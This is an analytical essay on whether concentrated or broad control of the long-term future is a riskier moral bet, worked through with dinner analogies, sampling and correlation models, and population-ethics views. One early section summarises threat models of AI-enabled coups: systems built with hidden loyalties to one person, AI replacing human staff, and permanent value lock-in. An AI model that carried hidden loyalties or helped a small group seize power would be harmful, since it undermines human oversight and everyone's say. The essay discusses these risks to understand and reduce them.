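# Concentrated control of the long-term future as a high-variance moral bet

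## The argument that fewer controllers make a riskier future

Concentrated control of the long-term future means that one person or a small group decides what happens to the resources available to humanity and its successors over a very long time. Under broad control, a large and varied population makes those decisions. People who study the long-term future disagree about which would be better, and they disagree partly about risk. A future shaped by a few people's values could be wonderful or dreadful, depending on who those people are. A future that combines the values of billions seems less likely to reach either extreme, and some conclude that it would be safe but mediocre.

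The argument is at least as old as Plato's *Statesman*, whose main speaker sorts governments by the number of rulers and by whether they keep to the law. Rule by one person is the best kind when lawful and the worst when lawless. Rule by the many is the worst lawful kind and the best lawless kind, because it can do "nothing great, either good or bad" (Harold North Fowler's 1925 translation). Rule by a few falls in between. Plato reasons that the many hold power in shares too small to accomplish much, whereas the modern argument is mostly about values that offset one another. The economist Bryan Caplan gives a simple version in Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, in which a smart dictator who wants growth pursues it, a sociopathic one ruins the country, and democracies compromise. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) recounts the finding that growth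 varies more across autocracies than across democracies, which economists call the "autocratic gamble".

### What control means, and how a few people could get it

A controller is any person or group whose values help determine what happens to the future's resources, and its share of control is the fraction of decision-making power or resources it holds. Nobody today has a share close to 100%. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, points out in its profile *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of world output, that no company earns even 1% of it, and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. This dependence spreads power through a society whether or not the dictator likes it.

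Those who expect control to become concentrated mostly expect AI to remove that dependence. Davidson and colleagues argue that once AI systems outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, a head of state could replace human staff with systems loyal to one person, the head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later deploys, or a handful of officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves. The leaders of a coup in the leading country might then extend their control to the rest of the world and use AI to preserve their goals indefinitely (lock-in). 80,000 Hours adds slower routes, in which a company or country grows rich enough to ignore existing institutions while most people can no longer tell what is going on. The groups that end up in control could differ enormously in size. *The value of moral diversity*,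 an essay from the research organisation Forethought, contrasts coups by a few people with automation that shifts wealth to the owners of capital, and with the dominance of one country, which might leave power with all its citizens.

### The premises

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Possible controllers differ in their values.
2. How good the future is depends on the values that guide it.
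3. When many controllers share control, unusually good and unusually bad values partly offset one another. When there are few controllers, little offsetting takes place.
4. So concentrated control makes very good and very bad futures both more likely, and broad control makes a future near the middle more likely.

The argument works only if the differences in premise 1 are deep. If everyone who thought long enough arrived at the same correct view of what is good, and acted on it, one controller would do as well as a billion. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts thought even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of a mostly great future, since the dictator would work out what matters and then pursue it. The essay is sceptical. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still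 close together after ten metres, but very far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people may agree about health or wealth now only because they have not yet pursued their different values very far.

Premise 2 assumes that someone controls the future. Forethought also describes a future that nobody chooses and that evolutionary forces shape, where any controller's values would matter much less. When people do have control, they can still make serious mistakes, even amid abundance. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) considers a future in which digital minds far outnumber biological ones. A society that treats digital minds as property might lose most of the value it could have had. A society that gives them the vote would hand them control, and it might also lose most of that value if there is something distinctively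 important about human values. Which choice is the mistake depends on ethics, and controllers with different ethical views would choose differently.

I think most of the difficulty is in premise 3.

Controllers can offset one another's moral errors only if their values vary independently. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, note a similar condition in Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter if the voters are competent enough and their errors are independent, so that they can cancel out. A thousand employees of one company, with similar backgrounds and one ideology, may amount to only a few independent controllers. And if nearly everyone alive has the same moral blind spot, adding more people won't average it out.

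Offsetting also fails when one person can ruin the outcome for everyone. Forethought's essay on moral diversity includes a model with "destroyers", who might, for example, cause a physical catastrophe on a galactic scale. Each additional controller raises the chance that at least one is a destroyer, so broad control also carries a risk of an extremely bad outcome. The essay describes such unilateral destruction as rather unlikely. 80,000 Hours lists more familiar dangers of divided power, including great-power war and bioweapons that many different actors could obtain.

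### A dinner for a hundred households

Suppose a street of a hundred households is planning a dinner. Ten of the neighbours cook superbly, eighty cook passably, and ten are careless enough to make people ill. A dinner scores 1 if it is the best the street could manage, 0 if it is worth nothing, and below 0 if it is worse than nothing. A superb cook's dinner scores 1, a passable cook's 0.4, and a careless cook's −0.2. The street can draw one name from a hat and let that person cook everything, or it can ask each household for one dish.

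The expected value of the draw is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability: 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.4. The shared table also scores 0.4 if its score is the average of its dishes, but the two plans differ in spread. Variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their expected value, is 0.072 for the draw and zero for the shared table. The draw's standard deviation, the square root of its variance, is about 0.27. The tails are the extreme outcomes at either end, here the scores of 1 and −0.2. The draw has a one-in-five chance of producing one of them, and the shared table has no chance. A tail is fat when extreme outcomes are more probable than they would be under a bell curve.

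So far the shared table's score has been a plain average. Suppose instead that the guests care only about superb dishes, and that everything depends on what fraction of the table is superb. With everyone cooking, that fraction is one tenth. With one cook, there is a one-in-ten chance that it is the whole table and otherwise it is zero. Which plan is better now depends on the curvature of the function that turns the fraction into a score:

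| How the score responds to the superb fraction | Everyone cooks | One cook, expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concave (square root of the fraction) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Linear (the fraction itself) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Convex (square of the fraction) | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Under a concave function, each additional share adds less than the last, as when guests ignore the dull dishes and fill their plates from the few good ones. Under a convex function, each adds more than the last, as might happen with a tasting menu whose courses depend on one another, so that a partly superb menu is hardly better than a dull one. Under a linear function, each share adds the same amount.

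The value of the future can be measured on the same kind of scale. MacAskill defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a near-best future as one with at least 90% of that value, and a mostly great future as one with at least 50%. These percentages are defined by gambles, so a future worth 0.4 is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of early extinction, which has a value of 0. Futures worse than extinction have negative values, and the definition allows values below −1.

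### What a verdict needs

The premises imply that fewer controllers produce a wider spread of outcomes, which is neither good nor bad in itself. A model in Forethought's essay on moral diversity illustrates this. Most controllers in the model are easily satisfied, and what they leave over goes to rare idealists with the correct values and to equally determined rivals with incompatible ones. Once the group is large enough to include some of both, adding controllers brings the idealists' share closer to its expected value without changing the expected value itself. In smaller groups, each added controller does raise the expected share, because the group may not yet include an idealist. To prefer either concentrated or broad control, a person needs a further premise about averages, the shape of value, attitude to risk, or reversibility.

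The averages were equal because the cook was drawn from a hat, but nobody expects the controllers of the future to be chosen at random. If the cook is instead a pushy neighbour, and pushy neighbours are careless 20% of the time and passable 70%, the expected score of the one-cook dinner drops from 0.4 to 0.34. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power have other bad traits, though it acknowledges that the route to power might select for competence, or for someone who took over reluctantly to prevent something worse.

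Even when controllers are no better or worse than anyone else, the choice between concentrated and broad control can depend on how value changes with the share of control that good people hold. If a small share secures most of what is valuable, perhaps because its holders can trade for the rest, value is concave in that share and broad control is better. If a good future requires getting many things right at once, value may be convex, and a small chance of complete control by good people can be worth more than a guaranteed small share.

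A risk-averse person will accept a somewhat lower expected value in return for less spread in outcomes, and so leans towards broad control. This argument has less force on MacAskill's scale, because its numbers are based on judgements about gambles and already reflect any caution in those judgements. Caution can still favour broad control if a moral view rejects the axioms that make such a scale possible, or if a person thinks it wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf, even when the gamble has better prospects.

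Concentrating control is a riskier bet when a bad outcome can't be reversed. Suppose a street draws lots to choose one person to cook everyone's dinner. If the neighbours can dismiss a careless cook after one evening and keep a superb one for good, drawing lots looks attractive, because a bad draw means one unpleasant dinner and a good one improves every dinner afterwards. Past dictatorships were reversible in a rough sense, because every dictator died. 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values permanently, and that strikes and uprisings would have no force once machines do the work and the fighting. Choosing who controls such a government would be like having to keep the first cook drawn, however bad.

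### Who is drawn to each side

Concentrated control appeals to people who expect broad control to waste most of the future's potential value. MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If someone forecasts that broad control will achieve 0.1 of that value, and treats value as linear, then a single controller with a better than one-in-ten chance of producing the best future is the better bet, as long as the failures are worth no less than 0. If there is also a one-in-ten chance of a future worth −1, the required chance of success doubles to one in five. MacAskill does not take this bet, and lists reducing the concentration of power among the promising ways to improve the future.

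Forethought's essay on convergence sets out and answers a more personal version of the argument. If the best future is a narrow target and nobody else will come to share your values, you seem to have reason to gather as much power as you can. The essay replies that in a world without convergence, a person who starts with a billionth of all power and multiplies it a hundredfold gains only about a millionth of the value that total control would bring. In a world where many people do converge, the future is already worth far more, and a lifetime of ordinary work could plausibly improve it by a larger proportion than that. This reply is weaker for people who could multiply their power by much more than a hundred, and they are the ones in a position to concentrate control.

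Opponents of concentrated control fear a bad ruler more than a mediocre future. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and argues that even well-meaning rulers have little reason to go on serving others once their power is secure. Many opponents also object to concentrated control whatever its results, because it deprives almost everyone of a say. This objection does not depend on variance, so someone who accepts it could reject even a benevolent dictator who was certain to succeed.

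## How the number of controllers changes the spread of outcomes

The dinner in the last section had either one cook or a hundred. Control of the future could also fall to a council of ten or a ruling party of a million, and a simple sampling model gives the spread of outcomes for any number of controllers.

Suppose a fraction p of a very large population has good values, meaning that these people would put resources to their best use. Someone draws N people at random and gives each an equal share of control, 1/N. Let S be the total share held by people with good values. Each controller adds 1/N to S with probability p and otherwise adds nothing, so the expected value of S is N × p/N = p, which does not depend on N.

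The variance of S depends on the number of controllers. With one controller, S is either 1 or 0, and its variance is p(1 − p). With N controllers, each contributes p(1 − p)/N², because dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N². If the draws are independent, their variances add, so the total is p(1 − p)/N. Pollsters rely on the same fact. *Effective Sample Size* (Leinster, 2014) explains that the average answer of N independent respondents has 1/N of the variance of a single answer.

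If p = 0.1, the standard deviation of S is 0.3 for one controller, 0.095 for ten and 0.0095 for a thousand. With one controller, there is a 10% chance that everything goes to good values and a 90% chance that nothing does. With ten, there is still a 35% chance that nothing does, but the chance that half or more does is only about one in 600. With a thousand, the share that goes to good values is almost certainly between 7% and 13%.

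Going from one controller to ten removes 90% of the variance, and adding the rest of humanity can remove only the remaining 10%. If this model were complete, replacing a dictator with a council of ten would narrow the spread of outcomes far more than expanding control from a thousand people to eight billion.

That conclusion is less reassuring when good values are rare, because the spread then matters relative to the mean. This relative spread is roughly 1/√(pN) for small p. In Forethought's essay on convergence, as little as one person in a million can count as a meaningful fraction of people who converge on the correct moral view. At p = 0.000001, a group of a thousand has only a 0.1% chance of including at least one such person. Matching the relative spread of a thousand controllers at p = 0.1 would take a hundred million controllers.

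### Controllers who resemble one another

The formula so far assumes independent draws, which the employees of one company, for example, are not. Let r be the correlation between any two controllers' values, where 0 means that one person's values carry no information about the other's and 1 means that the two always match. The variance of S now includes a term for every pair of controllers. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each contributing r × p(1 − p)/N², and adding these to the N individual terms gives

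variance of S = p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/N].

As N grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero, leaving r. Dividing the single-controller variance by the variance with N controllers gives the effective number of controllers, N/(1 + (N − 1)r), which is the number of independent controllers that would produce the same spread. When r is positive, this number cannot exceed 1/r. A million controllers produce about the same spread as ten independent ones if r = 0.1, and as two if r = 0.5.

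Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between members' values makes a party of a million as risky as a council of ten people whose values are uncorrelated. With p = 0.1, learning that one member has good values raises the chance that another does from 10% to 19% at that correlation.

The same arithmetic applies to combining expert opinions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources with correlated errors and found that the upper bounds on their combined precision "tend to be remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that a panel of dependent experts is worth only as much as an independent panel of the same size or smaller.

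Surveys of values allow a rough estimate of r for people from one country. *Differences in work values* (2014) attributes about 85% of the total variation in work values to differences among people within the same country. The other 15% or so is between countries, which means a correlation of about 0.15 between two people from the same country. If that figure carried over to the values that matter for the long-term future, a country of a billion people would count as fewer than seven independent draws from the world's population.

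The figure is open to doubt, partly because attitudes to work are a poor proxy for views about what to do with a galaxy. Survey answers are also noisy, and the noise counts as variation within countries, so the real correlation is probably higher. Members of a leadership that recruits for loyalty would presumably be much more alike than a random set of compatriots. But the general pattern is well supported. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three large data sets, one of which covered nearly 85,000 people in 62 countries. Schwartz (2014), in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture*, draws on that work to conclude that values vary much more within countries than between them.

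Fischer and Schwartz also found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values have priority, which is good news unless people agree because they all overlook the same thing.

Uncertainty about p has the same effect as correlation. Suppose nobody knows whether 20% of humanity holds good values or no one does, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The expected share is still 0.1. But if every living person gets an equal share of control, S will be either 0.2 or 0, with a variance of 0.01. That is one ninth of the single-controller variance, the same as with nine independent controllers. The claim that broad control is safe therefore depends on knowing roughly how common good values are, and people who disagree about ethics will not agree on that.

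Correlation can also reduce the spread of outcomes. Leinster points out that when individuals are negatively correlated, the effective sample size can be larger than the number of people in the sample. If there are ten equally common moral views and exactly one is right, ten people drawn at random have a 35% chance of including nobody who holds the right view. A council with one seat for each view always gives the right view a tenth of the control, so the spread is zero. (The correlation between any two seats is −1/9.) The council's designers need to know which views exist, but they don't need to know which one is right.

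### Unequal shares

So far every controller has held the same share. If the shares are unequal and the controllers are independent, the variance of S is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared shares. The effective number of controllers is then one divided by that sum. Political scientists commonly use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

Squaring gives large shares disproportionate weight. If one person holds half of all control and a million others divide the rest equally, the sum of squares is barely above 0.25 and the effective number is just under four. The million others matter a lot for the expected share, since together they hold half of all control, but they add almost nothing to the spread. If the one person holds 90%, the effective number drops below 1.25, and the outcome is nearly as much of a gamble as under a dictatorship. If the largest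 share is 10% and the rest is widely divided, the effective number is nearly 100.

Unequal shares and correlation together reduce the effective number of controllers more than either does alone. The bracket in the earlier formula becomes r + (1 − r) × the sum of squared shares. With r = 0.1, the world in which one person holds half has an effective number of about three.

The number of controllers is a poor guide to risk. If one person keeps half the power, or if everyone thinks alike, the number of people with some say could rise from a thousand to a billion without much change in the spread of outcomes.

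### When spread changes the average

Because of Jensen's inequality, the expected value of the future can depend on N even though the expected share does not. The average of a function's values is never more than its value at the average input if the function is concave, and never less if it is convex.

The dinner showed the two ends of the range. A lone cook scored the same under every curve, because 0 and 1 are their own squares and square roots, while sharing the cooking helped under the square root and hurt under the square. With p = 0.1 and independent controllers, the sampling model shows how quickly the gap opens:

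| Controllers | Standard deviation of the share | Expected value if value is the share | If value is its square root | If value is its square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.010 |

For the square, the expected value is exactly p² plus the variance, so someone who thinks value works this way should welcome any increase in variance. On this view, a million people with a correlation of 0.1 are therefore worth 0.019, the same as ten independent people.

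These figures assume that the controllers are random draws from one population, but the effect of spreading control is more general. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, compares a portfolio divided among several risks with a "one-basket" portfolio that stakes everything on one of them, chosen at random with probabilities equal to the portfolio weights. The equivalent comparison for control is between a council and a lottery. The council's members may have any shares and any values, as long as the result is the average of what each would do, weighted by their shares. In the lottery, one member takes full control, with a probability equal to their share on the council.

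Once the members are known, the expected result of the lottery equals the result of the council. The lottery is therefore the council plus noise that averages to zero, so it has the same mean and at least as much spread. A person whose valuation of the result is concave prefers the council, and a person whose valuation is convex prefers the lottery. This doesn't require the members to be independent. If they are all alike, sharing control gains little, but it is still no riskier than the lottery.

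A similar result holds for investing. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) recounts Paul Samuelson's 1967 result on dividing a budget among independent investments whose returns have the same distribution and a finite mean. A risk-averse investor should divide the budget equally, and a risk-seeking one should put it all into a single investment. More generally, under these conditions, making the shares more equal always reduces the spread of returns.

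The requirement of a finite mean matters because, without it, dividing control can make very large harms more likely. Suppose that the harm a controller would do with complete control exceeds x with probability x^(−a), for any x above 1. The smaller a is, the fatter the tail, and when a is 1 or less the expected harm is infinite. Suppose also that n such people share control equally, and each does 1/n of the harm they would have done alone. One person's contribution exceeds x only if their harm under complete control would have exceeded nx, which has probability (nx)^(−a). For large x, the chance that at least one of the n people does this much harm is about n^(1−a) × x^(−a). A hundred controllers are therefore about a hundred times less likely than one to cause a very large harm if a = 2, but about ten times more likely if a = ½.

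Vincent studies conditions under which dividing a loss raises the chance of exceeding any given threshold. Under these conditions, anyone who prefers less harm should leave the loss undivided, whatever their attitude to risk. For benefits with the same kind of tail, everyone should divide them instead.

It is unclear how much this result matters for the long-term future. Finite resources presumably limit how much harm anyone can do, which makes the mean finite, so the strict result fails. But if harms followed such a distribution up to a very high limit, they would still behave in nearly the same way well below it. The averaging argument for broad control is therefore stronger if the worst controllers are not too much worse than the merely bad ones.

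### An exchange about concentrated power

In August 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about using evidence and reason to do good, discussed this distinction between spread and average. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) had posted *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of Forethought's essay on convergence. The essay warns that if only a few people have power, the correct moral views are less likely to be represented among them, which makes a mostly great future through trade and compromise less likely.

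A reader who posts as OscarD thought the conclusion was right, but possibly for the wrong reason. A small group drawn at random is more likely to include nobody with the correct view, but also more likely to include an unusually high proportion of people who have it. So a smaller group "just increases the variance", and whether that is bad depends on how value changes with the share of power held by people with correct values. It is bad on average if value is concave in that share, as it would be if trade let a small share achieve a lot. OscarD's test for concavity was whether 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as 1%.

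The sampling model supports the reader's point. With p = 0.1, the chance that at least one controller has good values is 10% for a single controller and 65% for ten. But when good values are represented, they hold all of the control with a single controller and only about 15% on average with ten. The expected share of control held by good values is therefore 10% in both cases. Better odds of representation favour a larger group only if a small good share is more than proportionally valuable. OscarD also noted that power-seekers may have worse values on average.

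MacAskill replied the next day that this was the argument the essay was meant to make. Moorhouse also agreed, but wrote that reasonable views on which value is concave in good things tend to be more sensitive to bad things. There may be particular ways of bringing about a lot of disvalue, so the expected quantity of bads could grow with the number of actors much as the goods do.

Suppose that 10% of people have good values, 10% have harmful ones, and the rest do neither good nor harm, and that the value of the future is the square root of the share of control held by people with good values minus the square root of the share held by people with harmful ones. Moving from one controller to the whole population then raises both the expected goods and the expected bads from 0.1 to 0.32. The net value stays at 0, so concavity no longer favors broad control. If bads count double, broad control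 lowers the net value from −0.1 to −0.32. If the damage is instead proportional to the harmful share, the expected bads stay at 0.1 and broad control raises the net value from 0 to 0.22. So Moorhouse's worry is serious only if a small harmful share can do a large part of the possible damage.

*No easy eutopia* describes moral views on which a tiny share of bad things can stop the future from being mostly great. These views put an upper bound on how much value good things can add to the future, and they count goods and bads separately before adding them up. Suppose that a pleasant civilisation around one star is enough to get halfway to the upper bound, and that bads count as heavily as goods. A civilisation spread across all 10²² stars within reach could then get close to the bound by using almost any share of its resources well, but it would fail to be mostly great if as little as one part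 in 10²² of its resources went to bad things.

Under an extreme version of this view, the best number of controllers is somewhere between one and everyone. Suppose a single good controller secures a value of 1, a single harmful controller subtracts 1, and further controllers of either kind make no difference. If 10% of people are good and 1% are harmful, the expected value for N controllers is 0.99^N − 0.9^N. That is 0.09 for one controller and practically zero for a thousand, since a group of a thousand almost certainly includes both kinds. The expected value peaks at about 0.71 with 25 controllers, a group that probably includes someone good and no one harmful.

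## How steeply value falls away from the best futures

In the sampling models, people either had good values or did not. Most people are presumably right about some moral questions and wrong about others, so the bet on concentrated control also depends on how much a future shaped by partly right values is worth. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a future is usually worth little compared with what was possible. They call a near-best future a "eutopia", and they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve even half the value of the best feasible one.

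The claim applies to futures in which nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. People who aim at a narrow target can still hit it. For example, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

### How a rich, free society could fall short

On a view that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism", a future in which people are rich and can live as they like is already mostly great, so nobody needs to aim at anything more specific. The test case is a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion very happy people alive at any time. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, they bargain instead of going to war, and hardly any animals or digital minds suffer.

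Such a society could still lose most of its potential value without anyone in it complaining. If every happy life adds value, a civilisation that stays in one solar system gives up nearly everything it could have achieved. A society might also have the wrong idea of a good life. It might fill the galaxy with minds that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. If only conscious experience matters, this is a far better use of resources than a galaxy of rich, striving human lives, but it is a waste if friendship and knowledge matter too. Some of these choices have no safe option. For example, settling other stars is a catastrophe on certain environmentalist views, but so is leaving them empty on views that prize flourishing lives.

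Moorhouse and MacAskill use examples from the present to show that a single flaw can destroy this much value. An opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million wrongs a year, a cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of preventable diseases, and anyone who cares about animals sees tens of billions living in misery on farms. I find these examples only partly convincing as evidence about a rich future. Wealth would probably end most preventable deaths, but it would not settle whether abortion is wrong.

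### Value as a product of factors

One way to model this fragility is to treat the value of the future as a product of several factors, so that a score near zero on any of them brings the whole product close to zero. Similarly, a person with money, close friends and otherwise good health may still have a poor life because of chronic pain, which lowers the value of that life by more than it would if the factors were simply added together.

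In the essay's toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product of five independent factors is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. One future in a thousand reaches 0.48, and only about 1.5% reach half that score.

Elsewhere in the same series, MacAskill uses this model to make an argument for concentrated control. If the five factors are perfectly correlated, so that a future scores the same on all of them, the expected product rises from 1/32 to 1/6, even though the average score on each factor is unchanged. A single decision-maker who settles all the major questions might create such a correlation, and could therefore do better than many separate decision-makers while doing somewhat worse on each question. The single decision-maker's average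 score per factor could fall from 0.5 to about 0.36 before the advantage disappeared. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but urges caution because centralised power has a terrible record.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review of the series, points out that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than nothing. This is a serious omission for anyone betting on a single controller. If the factor for how digital minds fare can drop to −1, a controller who gets only that factor wrong, and so builds a large and lasting civilisation, would cause much more misery than one who gets the other factors wrong too.

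The reviewer also notes that hundreds of factors would make the expected value vanishingly small, though how small depends on how correlated the factors are. With a hundred factors, the expected product is about 10⁻³⁰ if they are independent and about 0.01 if they are perfectly correlated.

### Blending, dividing and drawing lots

How one decision-maker compares with many depends on how the many combine their values. They can average their values into one policy for everyone, divide the resources so that each view governs its own share, or draw lots and let the winning view govern everything.

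Suppose that each of five factors is either right (1) or wrong (0), and that half the population is right on each. A blended policy is half right on every factor, so it scores 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If being right on one factor is independent of being right on the others, only one person in 32 is right on all five, so a controller chosen at random also has an expected score of about 0.03. Dividing the resources equally among everyone gives the same score, because one thirty-second of the resources goes to people who use them perfectly and the rest produces nothing.

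If the same half of the population is right about everything, the blend still scores 0.03, because half the population is still wrong on each factor. A random controller then has an even chance of scoring 1, and division scores 0.5 for certain. The table adds an intermediate case where one half of the population is right on each factor 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time.

| | Factors independent within a person | Some people more often right | Same people right on everything |
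|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dividing | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Drawing lots (expected score) | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

So the "mediocre middle" comes from blending, and broad control need not lead to it. Like the council in the last section, dividing resources gives the same expected score as the lottery without the spread, as long as each share adds its own value. In this example, the argument for gambling on a single controller applies only if the population can't divide its resources and has to average instead.

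Some questions are hard to divide, though. A common government either lets digital minds vote or doesn't, and people who want the stars left untouched won't be satisfied if only some are set aside. If one of the five factors has to be the same for everyone and the population blends it, the score for division in the last column falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and with two such factors it falls to 0.125. The expected score under a lone controller is still 0.5, so the argument for concentrated control regains some force when the most important decisions bind everyone.

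Blending also does better on questions of degree than it does in the example. If half the population gives suffering too much weight and the other half gives it too little, the average may be nearly right even though every individual is wrong. Voting differs from blending because a vote may pick one answer instead of averaging. If value is the average of the factors instead of their product, all three methods score 0.5 in every column.

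The gap between the rows depends on how strongly moral insight in one area correlates with insight in others. Perfect correlation seems unlikely to me, since a person could easily be right about digital minds and wrong about how large a population should be. But some people think harder about ethics than others, so complete independence seems unlikely too.

### Views on which more is always better

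When resources are divided, half of them produce half the value only if value is linear in resources. On a linear, unbounded view, such as the utilitarian view that adds up everyone's wellbeing, twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on such a view an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "fussy" because very few futures count as mostly great under them.

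A future that uses all the galaxies could still fall far short of the best one if the best uses of them are far better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky described moments during his epilepsy as worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both of exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

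*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophy paper from Forethought, examines a precise version of this idea, which is roughly that near-optimal uses of resources produce over a thousand times as much value per unit as the average of the other positive uses that people are likely to choose. The comparison is limited to likely uses because an outcome's rarity among all possible outcomes is no reason to expect people to fail to achieve it. For example, almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but we can still expect General Motors to make one.

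The paper also gives evidence against such a large gap. Perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. Imagine choosing between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. If the best possible experience were several thousand times better than your own best moments, you should take the three days, but most people would probably choose the ten years. However, human brains did not evolve to maximize happiness, so our imagination may be a poor guide, and the paper leaves the question open.

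### Views with a ceiling

A bounded view sets a ceiling on how good things can get. Whether this makes great futures easy to reach depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth curve is almost straight, so the view is linear in practice.

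To be easygoing, a view has to put a fairly low ceiling on the difference humanity makes. It must also say how good things combine with bad ones. Let v(x) = 1 − 2⁻ˣ for x units of good, so that one unit gets halfway to the ceiling, and let bads mirror this below zero. Separate aggregation values g units of good and b units of bad at v(g) − v(b). Joint aggregation subtracts first, and gives v(g − b) when goods exceed bads. Compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad with a future that has five units of good and no bads:

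| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Separate aggregation | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Joint aggregation | 0.998 | 0.97 |

Under separate aggregation, as the last section described, one star's worth of bads can spoil a civilisation spread across every reachable star. Joint aggregation is much more forgiving, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it probably makes great futures easy to achieve. But it strangely implies that a future with a million units of good and a million of bad is worth 0, and that adding a single unit of good raises its value to 0.5. If there is no limit to how much bads can count, such a view may also favour human extinction, because even a tiny chance of an enormously bad future outweighs any good future, whose value is capped.

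How the lottery over controllers compares with divided control depends heavily on which of these views is right. Suppose that 10% of people would use their share of a huge stock of resources for good, 5% would use theirs to do equal harm, and the rest would do neither. Under joint aggregation with a floor at −1, dividing control leaves an enormous surplus of good and scores almost 1, whereas choosing one controller at random has an expected score of only 0.05. If the two percentages are swapped, division scores almost −1 and the lottery −0.05. Under joint aggregation, then, broad control is a very good or a very bad idea depending on which group is larger. Under separate aggregation, division scores about 0 either way, as it did in the last section's example with a thousand controllers.

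A newer kind of bounded view gives a further reason to divide control. *The Saturation View* (MacAskill 2026), developed with Christian Tarsney, proposes that near-duplicates of existing lives add less and less value. Forethought explains that under nearly all existing theories of population ethics, endless copies of the single best life would be best, because value depends on how well off people are and not on who they are. On the newer view, a dictator who filled the galaxies with copies of one perfect life would waste most of them, and a population with many ideas of a good life might do better even if some of those ideas were inferior.

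### The case for an easier target

Most people find the fussy views hard to accept when they consider the gambles those views recommend. Anyone who rates common-sense utopia below 0.5 has to prefer a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A linear view could recommend the gamble even if the chance of success were one in 100,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but they reply that every systematic view they can find that respects the opposing intuition has serious problems too. A defender of the easy target could answer that the intuition is more secure than any of those systematic views, or deny that all futures can be ranked on one scale.

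In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described several coherent outlooks that would make a great future easier to secure. For example, someone might only want their own part of the world to go well and the rest to avoid anything repugnant, or might want things that others could cheaply provide through trade. Moorhouse also cautioned that a "near zero" future need not be bleak, since one worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could still be wildly better than the world today.

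A reader in the thread accepted that the target is narrow but doubted that anyone should aim at it. If society will probably miss the island, the reader argued, it is better to improve the ship so that it keeps moving into better waters. This is close to defending broad control as a steady way to correct mistakes. The argument is persuasive if futures that are better than today but short of the best hold a good part of the achievable value, but on a strongly linear view they might hold almost none.

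The views can rank the same options differently, which is a further problem for people who are unsure which view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option, which has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and 5% chances each of eutopia and extinction, with an ambitious one, which has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The ambitious option resembles a bet on a promising dictator. On a linear view that puts common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and the dystopia at −1, the ambitious option has an expected value of 0.6 and the safe option 0.05. If value has a ceiling and a floor, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the safe option is better, with 0.77 against 0.6. If there is no floor and the dystopia counts as −10,000, the ambitious option is worth about −999.

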